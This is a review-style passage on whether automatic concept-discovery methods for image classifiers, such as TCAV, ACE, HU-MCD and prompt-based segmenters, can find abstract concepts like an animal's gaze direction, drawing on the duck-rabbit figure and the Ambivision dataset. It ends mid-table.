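# Can automatic concept discovery find abstract visual concepts? Image segments, internal activations and the case of gaze direction

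## Concepts, explanations and what makes a concept abstract

The duck-rabbit is a drawing of an animal's head that viewers can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The earliest known version appeared in a German humour magazine in October 1892. The American psychologist Joseph Jastrow took it up in 1899 and, according to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*, used it to argue that perception depends on mental activity as well as on the stimulus. Ludwig Wittgenstein later made it famous among philosophers. The ink is the same under both readings, but the shapes on the left are a bill when the figure is a duck and ears when it is a rabbit, as Dinishak describes in an essay on Wittgenstein. The direction of gaze also changes, with the duck looking left and the rabbit looking right, as mfok (2012) observes in *The aspect-blind*.

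The figure has since found a use in explainable AI, the field that studies why a trained model gives a particular output. Many explanations of image models are maps that mark the most influential pixels. Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) argued in *Do you see what I see?* that such a map could be identical for "duck" and "rabbit", because the two animals share their pixels. The map would then not show what separates them, which Newen and colleagues think is largely gaze. They called for explanations in terms of concepts instead, meaning properties that a person would name, such as "stripes", "wheel" or "looking to the left". Researchers disagree over whether a program can find such concepts in a trained network without help, and gaze direction is a hard test because it is not identical with any group of pixels. Gaze here means the gaze of the depicted animal, whereas much earlier work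 on gaze and image recognition tracked the eyes of people looking at the pictures.

### Maps of pixels and what lies behind them

An image classifier is a program that scores an image for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". It also returns scores for ambiguous images. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures along a scale from duck to rabbit and showed them to people and eight standard classifiers. The classifiers tended to switch to "rabbit" earlier along the scale than the people did. They therefore resolve the ambiguity in a regular way, which an explanation should be able to account for.

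Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer computes numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers that a layer computes for an image, or for one location in it, form a vector called the activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. In the lecture *Concept-based explanations*, Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) give the conventional account, in which the first layer detects edges, the next ones find parts, and the highest detect whole objects.

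An attribution map, or saliency map, relates the output directly to the input. In its simplest form, it gives the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Chen and colleagues point out that such a map shows where the important information is but not whether colour, texture or shape made it important. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrated the problem with two maps for the same photograph of a dog, which look essentially alike even though one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

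Maps for different classes can differ, however. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that an older technique gave indistinguishable maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" on a picture containing both a dog and a cat, and it introduced a method that tells the two apart. That case is easier than the duck-rabbit because the dog and the cat occupy different places, but location carries some information in the duck-rabbit too. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, moved a red circle across the figure and recorded the output of a model that describes images in words. "Rabbit" became more likely when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, and "duck" when it was near the duck's beak. A good attribution map might therefore highlight opposite ends of the head for the two readings, so the maps could be identical but are not necessarily so. Such maps do not contain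 the direction itself, and a person has to infer it from the highlighted spots.

There is some evidence that a network's activations hold more information than its final answer. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into many separate features. He found duck features and rabbit features active together in all twelve duck-rabbit pictures he tried. His threshold for "active" was lenient, since about half of the unambiguous pictures of the other animal would also have passed it. The result is still a reason to look for concepts inside the network rather than in the image itself.

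### Concept vectors and TCAV

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely defines a concept as a vector that represents the activations of the inputs relevant to it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way to obtain such a vector, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

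Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. She collects pictures of striped things (30 per concept were enough in one of the experiments) and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer $l$ and keeps the activations. Then she fits a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The concept vector $v_C$ is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

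The next step connects the vector to the prediction. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activation of image $x$ at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the remainder of the network, which turns that activation into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

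This is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activation moves a tiny step in the "striped" direction. An attribution map has one derivative for every pixel, while here there is one number for the whole image. The analyst computes it for every image in $X_k$, the set of zebra pictures, and reports the share for which it is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[ S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \right] .$$

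Here $n$ is the number of zebra pictures, and the term after the summation sign is 1 for a picture with a positive derivative and 0 for any other. The size of the derivatives therefore does not affect the score. If 80 out of 100 zebra pictures have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8.

Any two sets of pictures will yield some boundary, so a concept vector can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the fit, typically 500 times, against different random pictures. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In their experiments, this check ruled out a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras.

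They also compared TCAV with attribution maps in a setting where they knew roughly what the networks relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it depended on the object or the words. The TCAV scores closely matched this dependence. Fifty people who saw attribution maps instead identified the more important of the two only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result is especially damaging to the maps because the object and caption sit in different parts of the picture, which is where a map of locations should work best. However, TCAV had an advantage because the experimenters already knew which two concepts to test.

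The procedure does not require a concept to be a region. The examples are whole images, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a concept may be encoded across the whole image. An analyst could in principle collect images of animals looking left and animals looking right, and fit the boundary between the two sets. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative concept vector, and they used such vectors to compare striped with dotted and meshed textures. Whether the vector represented gaze would depend on the pictures. If most of the left-looking animals stood on grass, the vector might well represent grass instead. Chen and colleagues caution more generally that a single direction may be too simple for a complex concept, that the results vary with the layer, and that the response to a very small step may not mean much. Yeh and colleagues observe that a high score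 shows only that a concept is related to the prediction, and that the most important concept may be one nobody thought to test.

That last difficulty is the reason for automatic concept discovery, which Kim and colleagues named as future work. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes supervised from unsupervised methods. Supervised methods start from a concept that somebody has specified, usually with labelled examples, and check whether the network encodes it. Unsupervised methods look for clusters or directions among the activations without any labels. Nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand, but a person must still inspect and name the results, some of which may have no sensible name. A discovery method also needs a rule for what may count as a concept. One option is to admit only connected regions of an image, which makes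 the results easier for people to recognise.

### Three meanings of "pixel-level"

Newen and colleagues extend their objection from attribution maps to automatic discovery because, they argue, the discovery methods still work at the level of pixels. But "pixel-level" can mean several things, and an objection to one of them may not apply to the others.

An explanation can assign importance to pixels. Gradient maps do this directly. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), assigns importance to small patches called superpixels and displays those that favour a class. When a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the displayed patches showed the fretboard.

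"Pixel-level" can also describe where the candidate concepts come from. In ACE, a well-known discovery method, they start as image segments, which are connected regions produced by a segmentation algorithm. ACE groups similar segments together and uses TCAV to score the importance of each group as a concept, so the scores apply to concepts rather than pixels.

Finally, the term can describe how an explanation is presented. A method may find its concepts among activations and still show them as highlighted regions or cropped pictures, since people need something to look at. This presentation can fail even when the discovery works. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) shows image crops for the six concepts that most support "Alaskan Malamute" in one network, and for the six that most support "Siberian Husky". The two breeds look alike, and the crops are so similar that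 a reader can't tell from them why the network chose one breed over the other. The duck-rabbit problem therefore returns at the level of concepts whenever pictures are the only explanation of what a concept is.

Under this division, TCAV with user-supplied images is not pixel-level at all. LIME is pixel-level in its importance scores and display, and ACE is pixel-level in its candidates and display. Showing that a discovery method's output looks like a set of image regions does not prove that the method cannot find gaze direction.

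### Kinds of abstract concept

"Concept" has no settled definition in this literature either. Lee and colleagues list several in use: a human-interpretable feature that matters to the model's decision, a notion that natural language can describe, or a meaningful region within an image. Under the last of these, gaze direction would not be a concept, so it would be absent from the results by definition. The broader usage is more helpful, and "abstract" can then be reserved for properties that are not identical with any group of pixels, though these properties can be quite different from one another.

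Gaze direction and pose are attributes of the whole animal, because they depend on how its parts are arranged and no single part determines them. A mirrored photograph of a fox still shows the eye, the ears and the muzzle, but the fox now looks in the opposite direction.

Sameness is a relation between two shapes and belongs to neither of them alone. Lee and colleagues found that most research on concept-based explanation covered static attributes of images and regions, such as objects, parts, textures and colours, and little of it covered relations.

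The idea of chemistry has no fixed appearance. A rack of flasks can represent it, and so can a formula on a blackboard. In *Seeing the Intangible*, Presutti (2023) surveyed attempts to classify images by such ideas, including values and ideologies, and reported that even massive datasets had been of limited help. A small demonstration by Kim and colleagues suggests one reason. They fitted a concept vector to pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes. The vector had apparently captured the suits that the pictures had in common, rather than what makes someone a chief executive.

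A method could succeed with one of these and fail with another, so a result about "chemistry" is weak evidence about gaze. Gaze direction is the main case because the dispute over automatic discovery has centred on it. It is also comparatively easy to check, because people can usually agree which way an animal is looking and can express the answer as an angle.

The duck-rabbit shows that the same pixels are compatible with two directions of gaze, but not that viewers work out the direction before the animal. *Rapid detection of social interactions*, a psychological study, relied on the opposite order. Its experimenters tried to prime viewers with one of the animals so that the same figure would seem to face towards its neighbour or away from it. Newen and colleagues call gaze one way of telling the readings apart, but not the only one.

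Researchers who defend the use of image segments hold that grouping them by their activations already gives concepts that people recognise and that matter to the prediction. Newen and colleagues reply that grouping pieces of images cannot produce an abstract concept such as gaze direction. Other researchers decompose the activations directly, so that a concept need not begin as a segment, and expect to find a wider range of concepts this way. Still others make gaze direction an explicit variable, with a value for each animal or person in the image, instead of relying on automatic discovery to find it.

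## The case for segments: discovery from image regions

One argument for explaining a classifier through image regions is that people can recognize what a region shows. A single pixel means nothing to a reader, while a photograph of a police van also shows a road, a sky and perhaps a pedestrian, so she cannot tell which of these the explanation is about. If she is shown a cut-out wheel instead, she can name it and check whether it matches cut-outs from other photographs. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) adds that masks have clear boundaries, which tie a decision to a particular object or part more explicitly than a heatmap does.

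Regions also need no labels, so a program can cut up every image and propose concepts that nobody had in mind. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues applied their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), to the "basketball" class of a well-known classifier and found that the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They then looked through 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst using TCAV would have had to think of jerseys before testing for them.

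### How ACE works

Ghorbani and colleagues did not attempt a precise definition of a concept. They listed three properties that a concept should have, without claiming that the list was complete:

- *Meaningfulness*: an example of the concept makes sense on its own, and different people associate similar meanings with it.
- *Coherency*: examples of the concept look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts.
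- *Importance*: the concept has to be present for the network to predict the class correctly.

Coherency is already difficult for gaze direction to satisfy. A fox and a duck that both look left share little visually except that direction, whereas a fox looking left closely resembles its mirror image.

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, for 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They randomly chose 50 training images for each class, which was enough because the typical parts of a class appear in most of its images.

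ACE first cuts the images into segments using SLIC, a fast algorithm that joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. It runs SLIC three times on every image to get 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments are meant to capture whole objects, the medium ones parts, and the small ones textures and colours. This gives about 7,250 segments per class. Many are poor because SLIC doesn't use information about what the image shows, so it may join half a wheel to a piece of road. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted this because SLIC is fast and let them choose any resolution, and they relied on later steps to remove the bad segments.

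ACE then needs a way to tell which segments are alike. A person could sort them by eye, but ACE uses the classifier itself. It enlarges each segment to the size of a normal input, fills the area around it with a uniform grey (117.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, which Inception-V3 treats as zero), and passes this picture through the network alone. It records the activation $f_l(s)$ of segment $s$ at a late layer called mixed_8. The dissimilarity of two segments is the distance between their activations,

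$$d(s,t) = \lVert f_l(s) - f_l(t) \rVert_2 .$$

Earlier research had found that such distances in the late layers of a well-trained network agree fairly well with human judgements of similarity. Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, while later ones are better at matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and found that mixed_8 was the best compromise.

The next step groups the segments with k-means, an algorithm that places a fixed number $K$ of centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ among the activations and assigns each segment to the nearest one, so as to make

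$$\sum_{s} \min_{k} \lVert f_l(s) - \mu_k \rVert_2^2$$

as small as it can. ACE uses $K = 25$. Each of the 25 clusters is a candidate concept.

ACE then prunes the clusters in two steps. First, it keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, which removes segments that k-means had to assign to a cluster even though they resembled nothing else. This leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments. Second, it drops clusters that are rare in the class. With 50 images, a cluster stays if its segments come from more than 25 images, if it has more than 50 segments from at least 13 images, or if it has more than 100 segments in total. (The last two counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments.) This step is meant to separate what belongs to the class from what merely appeared in one photograph. For example, the asphalt cluster survives because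 nearly every police van stands on asphalt, while a lawn behind a single van is dropped.

Finally, ACE treats each remaining cluster like a set of example images collected by an analyst and computes its TCAV score. This score only approximates importance as Ghorbani and colleagues defined it, because it does not measure whether a concept is necessary. They thought any other importance measure could replace TCAV, and they checked the ranking separately by deleting concepts from images.

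The results are often easy to interpret. For "police van", the tyres and the police lettering came out as important and the asphalt did not. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats. People who looked at the clusters could usually see what the segments had in common.

Some clusters made no sense, though none of these ranked among the five most important concepts of any of the 100 classes. ACE also returned apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean with similarly high scores. This is encouraging for gaze, though Ghorbani and colleagues list it as a drawback. If ACE can divide the ocean by its state, it could in principle also divide fox heads into those facing left and those facing right. The network would have to separate the two directions more than it separates, say, red foxes from grey ones. Even then, both clusters would be concepts of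 the class "fox". ACE never compares segments from different classes, so it could not discover that a fox and a duck are looking the same way.

Ghorbani and colleagues limited their discussion to concepts "present in the form of groups of pixels", and they expected that more complex and abstract ones might be difficult to extract automatically. Newen and colleagues report that ACE did not find the concepts of eye and gaze. The failure to find gaze is consistent with that expectation, but the failure to find the eye is more surprising, because an eye is a group of pixels.

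Later work often adopted the restriction as a premise. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) explicitly assumed that every element of a concept is a connected patch of pixels. It clustered these patches with an encoder valued partly for its invariance to horizontal flipping, which reverses the direction of gaze.

### How HU-MCD repairs ACE

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues kept ACE's overall plan but replaced most of its parts. They objected that cropping, padding and resizing a segment can change its proportions and discard its original scale. The grey filling also adds noise, because a colour that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral for the network. They also objected to the pruning, which discards segments without accounting for how much information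 is lost.

Their method, HU-MCD, takes its regions from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects and parts in almost any picture. For each image, HU-MCD uses SAM's finest segmentation and ignores masks that cover less than one per cent of the picture. SAM's training data included human annotations, so its outlines tend to follow boundaries that a person would draw. Segments that join half a wheel to a piece of road should therefore be much rarer than in ACE.

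HU-MCD also avoids painting everything outside the segment grey. It sends the segment's mask through the network along with the image. A convolutional network computes each number in a layer from a small window of numbers in the layer below. After each layer, HU-MCD keeps the numbers that depend on the segment and discards those that depend only on its surroundings. The network then behaves roughly as if its input had the shape of the segment, and the segment keeps its original size and position.

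The edge of the mask is a problem because a window there covers both the segment and its surroundings. Balasubramanian and Feizi, who invented this kind of masking, filled a border around the segment with averages of the neighbouring pixels. SAM's outlines are so tight that such a border could erase the shape of a car tyre and leave a uniform patch. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore let the network's first layer process the whole image and start masking after it. The first layer of their classifier, ResNet50, has windows of 7 by 7 pixels, so a thin strip of the surroundings leaks in and preserves the outline. They slightly shrink masks that cover more than a quarter of the image, because a large background segment would otherwise reveal the silhouette of the animal cut out of it. They call this approach pragmatic and admit that it is imperfect.

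HU-MCD also replaces k-means, which finds compact clouds of points around a centre, with sparse subspace clustering, which finds points that lie on the same flat surface through the origin, such as a line or a plane. It approximates each activation by a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible, then groups activations that help to reconstruct one another. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per image, so the user does not have to set it, unlike the 25 in ACE.

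HU-MCD then represents each cluster as a subspace instead of a single vector. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the activity in a cluster, and keeps the leading ones as the concept. "Wheel" can therefore cover several recurring patterns of activation. HU-MCD also borrows a decomposition from an earlier method, MCD. The contributions of all the concepts, plus a remainder for whatever they miss, add up exactly to the class score. The remainder addresses the complaint about lost information, but these contributions can be computed only for layers connected to the output by linear operations alone.

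Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD on ten ImageNet classes, with 400 images per class. Participants found its concepts easier to recognise and tell apart than ACE's. Like the jerseys, some of the concepts were ones few people would have thought to test. For example, HU-MCD identified human hands as a concept for "tailed frog", presumably because people hold the frogs up for the camera.

Two of these changes bring region-based discovery closer to gaze direction. The user may draw images from the whole training set rather than from one class, so foxes and ducks can at least enter the same analysis. A subspace also allows for variation, so the activations of animal heads could in principle shift along one of its directions as the head turns. But HU-MCD does not look for such a direction. It measures how much of a segment's activation falls inside the "head" subspace, but not where in the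 subspace it falls, and it illustrates the concept with the highest-scoring segments, so a reader would see a row of heads and call the concept "head".

### Segmenters that accept a description

ACE uses SLIC and HU-MCD uses SAM to divide up an image without specifying what to look for. Some newer segmenters start from a written prompt. SAM 3, a successor to SAM, takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every instance of it. The phrase need not name a kind of object, so defenders of regions can now answer the objection that regions cannot be abstract. "The animal looking left" describes a region as well as "the fox" does, provided that a segmenter can find that region.

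*ConceptSeg-R1* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) sorts segmentation targets by what a segmenter needs to find them. A segmenter can find a dog or a car by appearance alone. Camouflaged animals, shadows and medical lesions are defined by their relation to the surroundings. Other targets require reasoning, often over several images, for example when the task is to find what has changed between two scenes.

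Their system, ConceptSeg-R1, puts a language model that can process images in front of SAM 3. The model receives reference images that illustrate the task, works out a rule from some of them, and checks the rule by locating the target in another reference image before it turns to the new one. During training, part of its reward is a product,

$$R_{\text{meta}} = \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{new}} \times \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{check}} .$$

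Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and correct regions, divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Because the two scores are multiplied, a lucky guess on the new image gets little credit if the rule failed on the check. A small additional module turns the model's internal states into a prompt for SAM 3, so the model does not have to reduce its reasoning to a few words or a box.

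SAM 3 alone scored 89.5 out of 100 for mask quality on ordinary categories, but only 51.3 on camouflaged objects and 38.1 on the most eye-catching object in a scene. The larger version of ConceptSeg-R1 scored 89.9, 84.8 and 92.7 on the same three tasks. It scored between 57.0 and 70.1 on the four kinds of reasoning task, which SAM 3 cannot do by itself. In one example, the system inferred that dehydration calls for water and selected a bottle.

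*Conversational Image Segmentation* (Sahoo and Gkioxari, 2026) comes even closer to the disputed kind of concept. It defines the task as finding the pixels that satisfy a request in everyday language, and it presents 1,687 human-checked pairs of requests and masks in five families: entities ("weathered wooden furniture"), spatial layout ("items blocking the walkway"), relations and events ("the player about to catch the ball"), affordances ("surfaces suitable for hot cookware"), and physics and safety ("objects likely to tip over"). The paper's model, ConverSeg-Net, joins a compact vision-language model to the part of SAM 2 that draws masks. The table gives the average overlap with the correct mask, in per cent, on the larger of the paper's two test sets.

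| Model | Entities | Spatial layout | Relations and events | Affordances | Physics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (13B), an earlier system | 60.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 50.1 | 46.6 |
| Seg-Zero (7B), an earlier system | 74.1 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 60.9 |
| ConverSeg-Net (3B) before conversational training | 66.0 | 60.5 | 64.6 | 52.3 | 41.8 |
| ConverSeg-Net (3B) | 74.0 | 70.9 | 74.1 | 68.7 | 64.2 |
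| ConverSeg-Net (7B) | 76.1 | 71.1 | 77.5 | 70.4 | 63.7 |

Affordances and physics remain the hardest categories for every model, but training on 106,000 automatically generated examples cut the smaller ConverSeg-Net's gap between entities and physics from 24.2 points to 9.8. No category is specifically about gaze direction. The closest is relations and events, on which the models do about as well as on entities. A prompt in that category like "the player about to catch the ball" seems to require some reading of posture. The training set also contains requests with no correct region, such as "the person standing" for a picture of someone sitting, and the model learns to return an empty mask for these. Given a picture of a fox looking left, a segmenter with similar training on gaze might return the fox for "the fox looking left" and an empty mask for "the fox looking right".

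### What a mask for "the animal looking left" shows

In a photograph of two foxes facing each other, the fox on the right is looking left. If a segmenter given the prompt "the animal looking left" reliably returns that fox in such pictures, it must be using something related to gaze. But the mask it returns is just the outline of a fox. The direction is in the prompt, so someone given the mask without the prompt would have to look at the picture to work out why this fox was chosen.

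With only one fox in the picture, a correct mask shows even less, because the segmenter could outline the right animal without using the words "looking left". Segmenters do make errors of this kind. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,146 edited photographs, each with one prompt that fits the object and one that is misleading. In one example, SAM 3 outlines a teddy bear in a snowy landscape with high confidence for the prompt "polar bear". Models often drew accurate masks for the misleading prompts, so the paper treats mask quality and concept understanding as separate matters. A fair test of gaze would show a segmenter each photograph and its mirror image, with the prompts "looking left" and "looking right", and give credit only if it produced a mask for the true prompt and none for the false one.

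An empty mask can also mislead. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) traced many of SAM 3's empty results to one number, the model's estimate of whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. When this number is low, SAM 3 suppresses every detection. For "camouflaged object", it returned a confident detection in only 2 per cent of the images in one test set, although every image contained one. When Wu and colleagues changed only this number, setting it to its maximum, the overlap with the correct region rose from 0.010 to 0.469. The wording of a prompt can have the same effect. In another set, SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93 per cent of the pictures but "see-through object" in only 1 per cent. So if SAM 3 returned nothing for "the animal looking left", information about gaze might still be present inside the model.

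Even a segmenter that passed every such test would be a different network from the classifier that needs explaining. Its success would show that gaze can be read from the photograph, but not that the classifier relies on it. An analyst might use the segmenter to collect left-looking and right-looking examples for a TCAV concept vector instead of labelling them herself, but she would still have to think of gaze first.

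*ConEx* (2026) also automates the choice of candidates. It lists written attributes for each class and passes them to GroundedSAM, a segmenter that accepts text. It keeps an attribute only if GroundedSAM can mask it in enough of the class's images and the masks cover enough of the object. An attribute such as "looking left" could get onto the list, but *ConEx* would keep it only if GroundedSAM could mask a region for it, and what that region shows would still be uncertain.

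The classifier's side of the problem has a more direct solution, which is to build a classifier out of regions. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) describe a model that cuts each image into segments with the help of a fixed list of concepts. It computes how strongly each concept is active in each segment, and from this a score $g_{i,y}$ for segment $i$ and class $y$. The total score of the class is a weighted sum,

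$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y},$$

where the weights $\alpha_{i,y}$ are learned and add up to 1. Each term is what one segment contributed to the prediction, so for this model there is no doubt that the classifier uses the regions. It also coped better than comparable concept-based models with misleading backgrounds. On photographs that place land birds over water and water birds over land, its accuracy for the worst-affected group was 72.0 per cent, against 65.1 for the best of the others.

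A drawback is that the method explains a new classifier rather than an existing one. It also depends on its list of concepts. If "looking left" were on the list, the model could show how much that concept, in the segment containing the fox's head, added to the score for "fox". But the concept's meaning would come from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a phrase, because training pushes the model's concept activations towards CLIP's ratings of each segment. If CLIP gave a head and its mirror image the same rating for "looking left", training would do little to make the model distinguish them, even though the explanation would still use the label "looking left".

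## The case against segments: gaze direction in ambiguous animal images

Newen and colleagues extend their duck-rabbit objection to all image regions, however accurately a program outlines them. People interpret such ambiguous pictures by attributing a direction or an intention to the animal, and a highlighted region contains neither. In their view, anything ACE assembles from segments is still a group of pixels. They want explanations to go beyond concepts that are useful for only one class, such as a basketball jersey, and use concepts that hold across a whole domain, such as gaze direction, which applies to every animal with eyes.

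Defenders of segments accept part of this argument. Ghorbani and colleagues motivated ACE partly by citing an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people who saw identical pixel-based explanations confidently drew contradictory conclusions.

A network may rely on different parts of the duck-rabbit for each reading, as the red-circle experiment suggested. Takatsuki and colleagues found further evidence in the internal vectors that their model, LLaVA, computes for each small patch of the drawing. Some patches favoured the word "bird" and others "rabbit". When the researchers set the vectors for one animal to zero, the probability of its name fell almost to zero.

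### Ambivision

To go beyond a single famous drawing, Newen and colleagues built Ambivision, a dataset of more than 200 pictures in which one animal is hidden in the body of another, such as a penguin in a horse. They generated the pictures with ChatGPT, in one case requesting an image that would look like a tiger about to pounce from one angle and a falcon swooping on its prey from another. Each usable picture took around 150 prompts, or roughly 30,000 in all. Only 41 pictures are in colour, because convincing colour illusions were harder to produce.

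Every picture comes with the class name, eye position (the right eye if two are visible), gaze direction and bounding box of both animals. The gaze direction is a vector of length one, or zero if the animal looks straight out of the picture. The team varied poses and directions within each class so that a network could not learn, for instance, that foxes always look left. Owls were difficult because they kept facing the viewer, but prompts for flying owls helped.

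The two animals in an Ambivision picture always differ in eye position, gaze direction or both. In one example, a lion and an eagle may look the same way but have their eyes in different places. In the duck-rabbit, the drawing that inspired Ambivision, the two animals instead share one eye and look in opposite directions. A map of pixels can show the difference in eye position between the lion and the eagle, so at least some Ambivision pictures are a less demanding test than the duck-rabbit.

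Many of the pictures may also contain two animals in a sense that the duck-rabbit does not. Takatsuki and colleagues asked five versions of LLaVA how many objects were in the duck-rabbit, and all of them answered "1" with high probability. They then tried a picture of a raven and a bear, in which the figure forms one animal and the background forms the other. Three of the five models gave "1" a much lower probability and often named both animals. An animal hidden inside another one's body could have a similar effect. If a network can correctly find both animals, it has less need to choose between readings, so there is less of a choice to explain.

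For Ambivision, Newen and colleagues kept pictures whose animals differ in eye position or gaze and put others in a separate folder, including one in which the animals share their gaze completely. Because of this selection, eye position and gaze help distinguish the animals in Ambivision, but the dataset can't show how often they would do so in other ambiguous pictures.

They also report no experiment on how other people see the pictures. Hu and colleagues ran one for their generated duck-rabbits, and used the answers to find the point on their scale where people were equally likely to answer "rabbit" or "duck". Without such a measurement, it is hard to know whether people would succeed on the Ambivision pictures that a classifier gets wrong.

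### Four explanation methods on merged animals

Newen and colleagues first applied two methods that produce attribution maps. Integrated Gradients tracks the class score as the input changes gradually from a blank image to the actual one, and assigns each pixel its share of the change. On a picture of a bear and a rabbit, the map for "bear" clearly marked the rabbit's head, and the maps for both animals marked the bear's face. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer, also worked less well where the two animals intermingle.

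They then tested PIP-Net, a classifier that bases its decisions on image patches resembling prototypes it learned in training. For the class "eagle", it marked both an eagle's feathers and the fur of the cheetah merged with it. One of its prototypes for the class included a tiger's eyes. The feathers and fur look alike, as Newen and colleagues intended, but they argue that a person would still draw a mental boundary between the two animals, because people think in concepts and the similar texture does not matter to them.

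These examples are weaker evidence against the explanations than they appear, because the fault could equally lie with the classifier. If a network treats the rabbit's head as evidence for "bear", a map that marks the head is correct. Newen and colleagues note that the model has difficulty distinguishing the two animals. PIP-Net's explanation is arguably useful, since it shows that the network has mistaken fur for feathers. Showing that the explanations are at fault would require pictures that the network classifies correctly for a known reason, with maps that miss that reason.

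ACE was the only automatic discovery method they tried, and they illustrate its output with three pictures for the class "bird". They could see nothing meaningful in one. In another, ACE had picked out the dots on a wing, which they did not consider a useful feature of birds in general. The last might have shown wings, along with a meaningless area at the bottom of the picture. They found no concept for the eye or gaze direction, and they say this is because ACE "clusters segmentations on a pixel-based level".

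This judgement is based on examples. Newen and colleagues give no score for how well ACE's clusters match the eyes or the directions, although their labels would have allowed one. For example, they could have checked whether the segments in each cluster came from animals looking in similar directions more often than chance. They also don't report how many pictures ACE received, which layer it used or how many clusters it formed. The result is best read as an observation that ACE produced nothing that looked like gaze in this setting.

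The explanation they offer for it is also imprecise. ACE cuts images up by pixel colour, but it clusters the segments by their activations in the classifier. Several other things could have gone wrong on these pictures:

- Most of the pictures are black and white, and SLIC relies on colour to find boundaries. Where the fur of one animal runs into the feathers of another, it has little to go on.
- ACE's finest setting divides a picture into 80 segments, so an average segment covers more than one per cent of the area. The eye of an animal drawn at full length is usually smaller than that and would end up in a segment with the surrounding fur. This could explain why ACE missed the eye.
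- Ghorbani and colleagues warned that ACE's resizing of segments works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportions. They also wrote that the method depends above all on the classifier being a reliable judge of similarity, and a classifier that confuses the animals is unlikely to be one.

It might also be correct for ACE to leave gaze out. ACE looks for concepts that are common in a class and important for predicting it, and in Ambivision no gaze direction is typical of birds, because the team varied the directions on purpose. "Looking left" is therefore not a concept of the class "bird" the way "wing" is. Newen and colleagues want to explain a decision about a single picture, such as why a network took the duck-rabbit for a duck. Gaze can help explain such a decision, but ACE is not designed to do that. The classifier may also not have used gaze at all, in which case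 a faithful account of it should not mention gaze.

To show that segmentation causes the failure, an experimenter would have to change only the segmentation, for example by replacing the SLIC segments with hand-drawn outlines of whole heads. If the clusters then separated heads by direction, the SLIC segments would be the cause. If they did not, the cause would lie in the classifier or the clustering. Newen and colleagues made no such comparison, so their claim that segments prevent ACE from finding gaze direction is a hypothesis.

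### Drawing the gaze into the picture

Newen and colleagues did take measurements in their training experiments. They took five networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, three ResNets and two VGGs, and trained them further on Ambivision for up to 1,000 passes through the data, using three learning rates (0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000005). For each network, they compared four versions of the pictures: plain, with an arrow for the gaze, with a mark on the eye, and with marks in random places. In a separate experiment, they left the pictures plain and supplied the eye position and direction as numbers.

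| What the network received | Gives eye position | Gives direction | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
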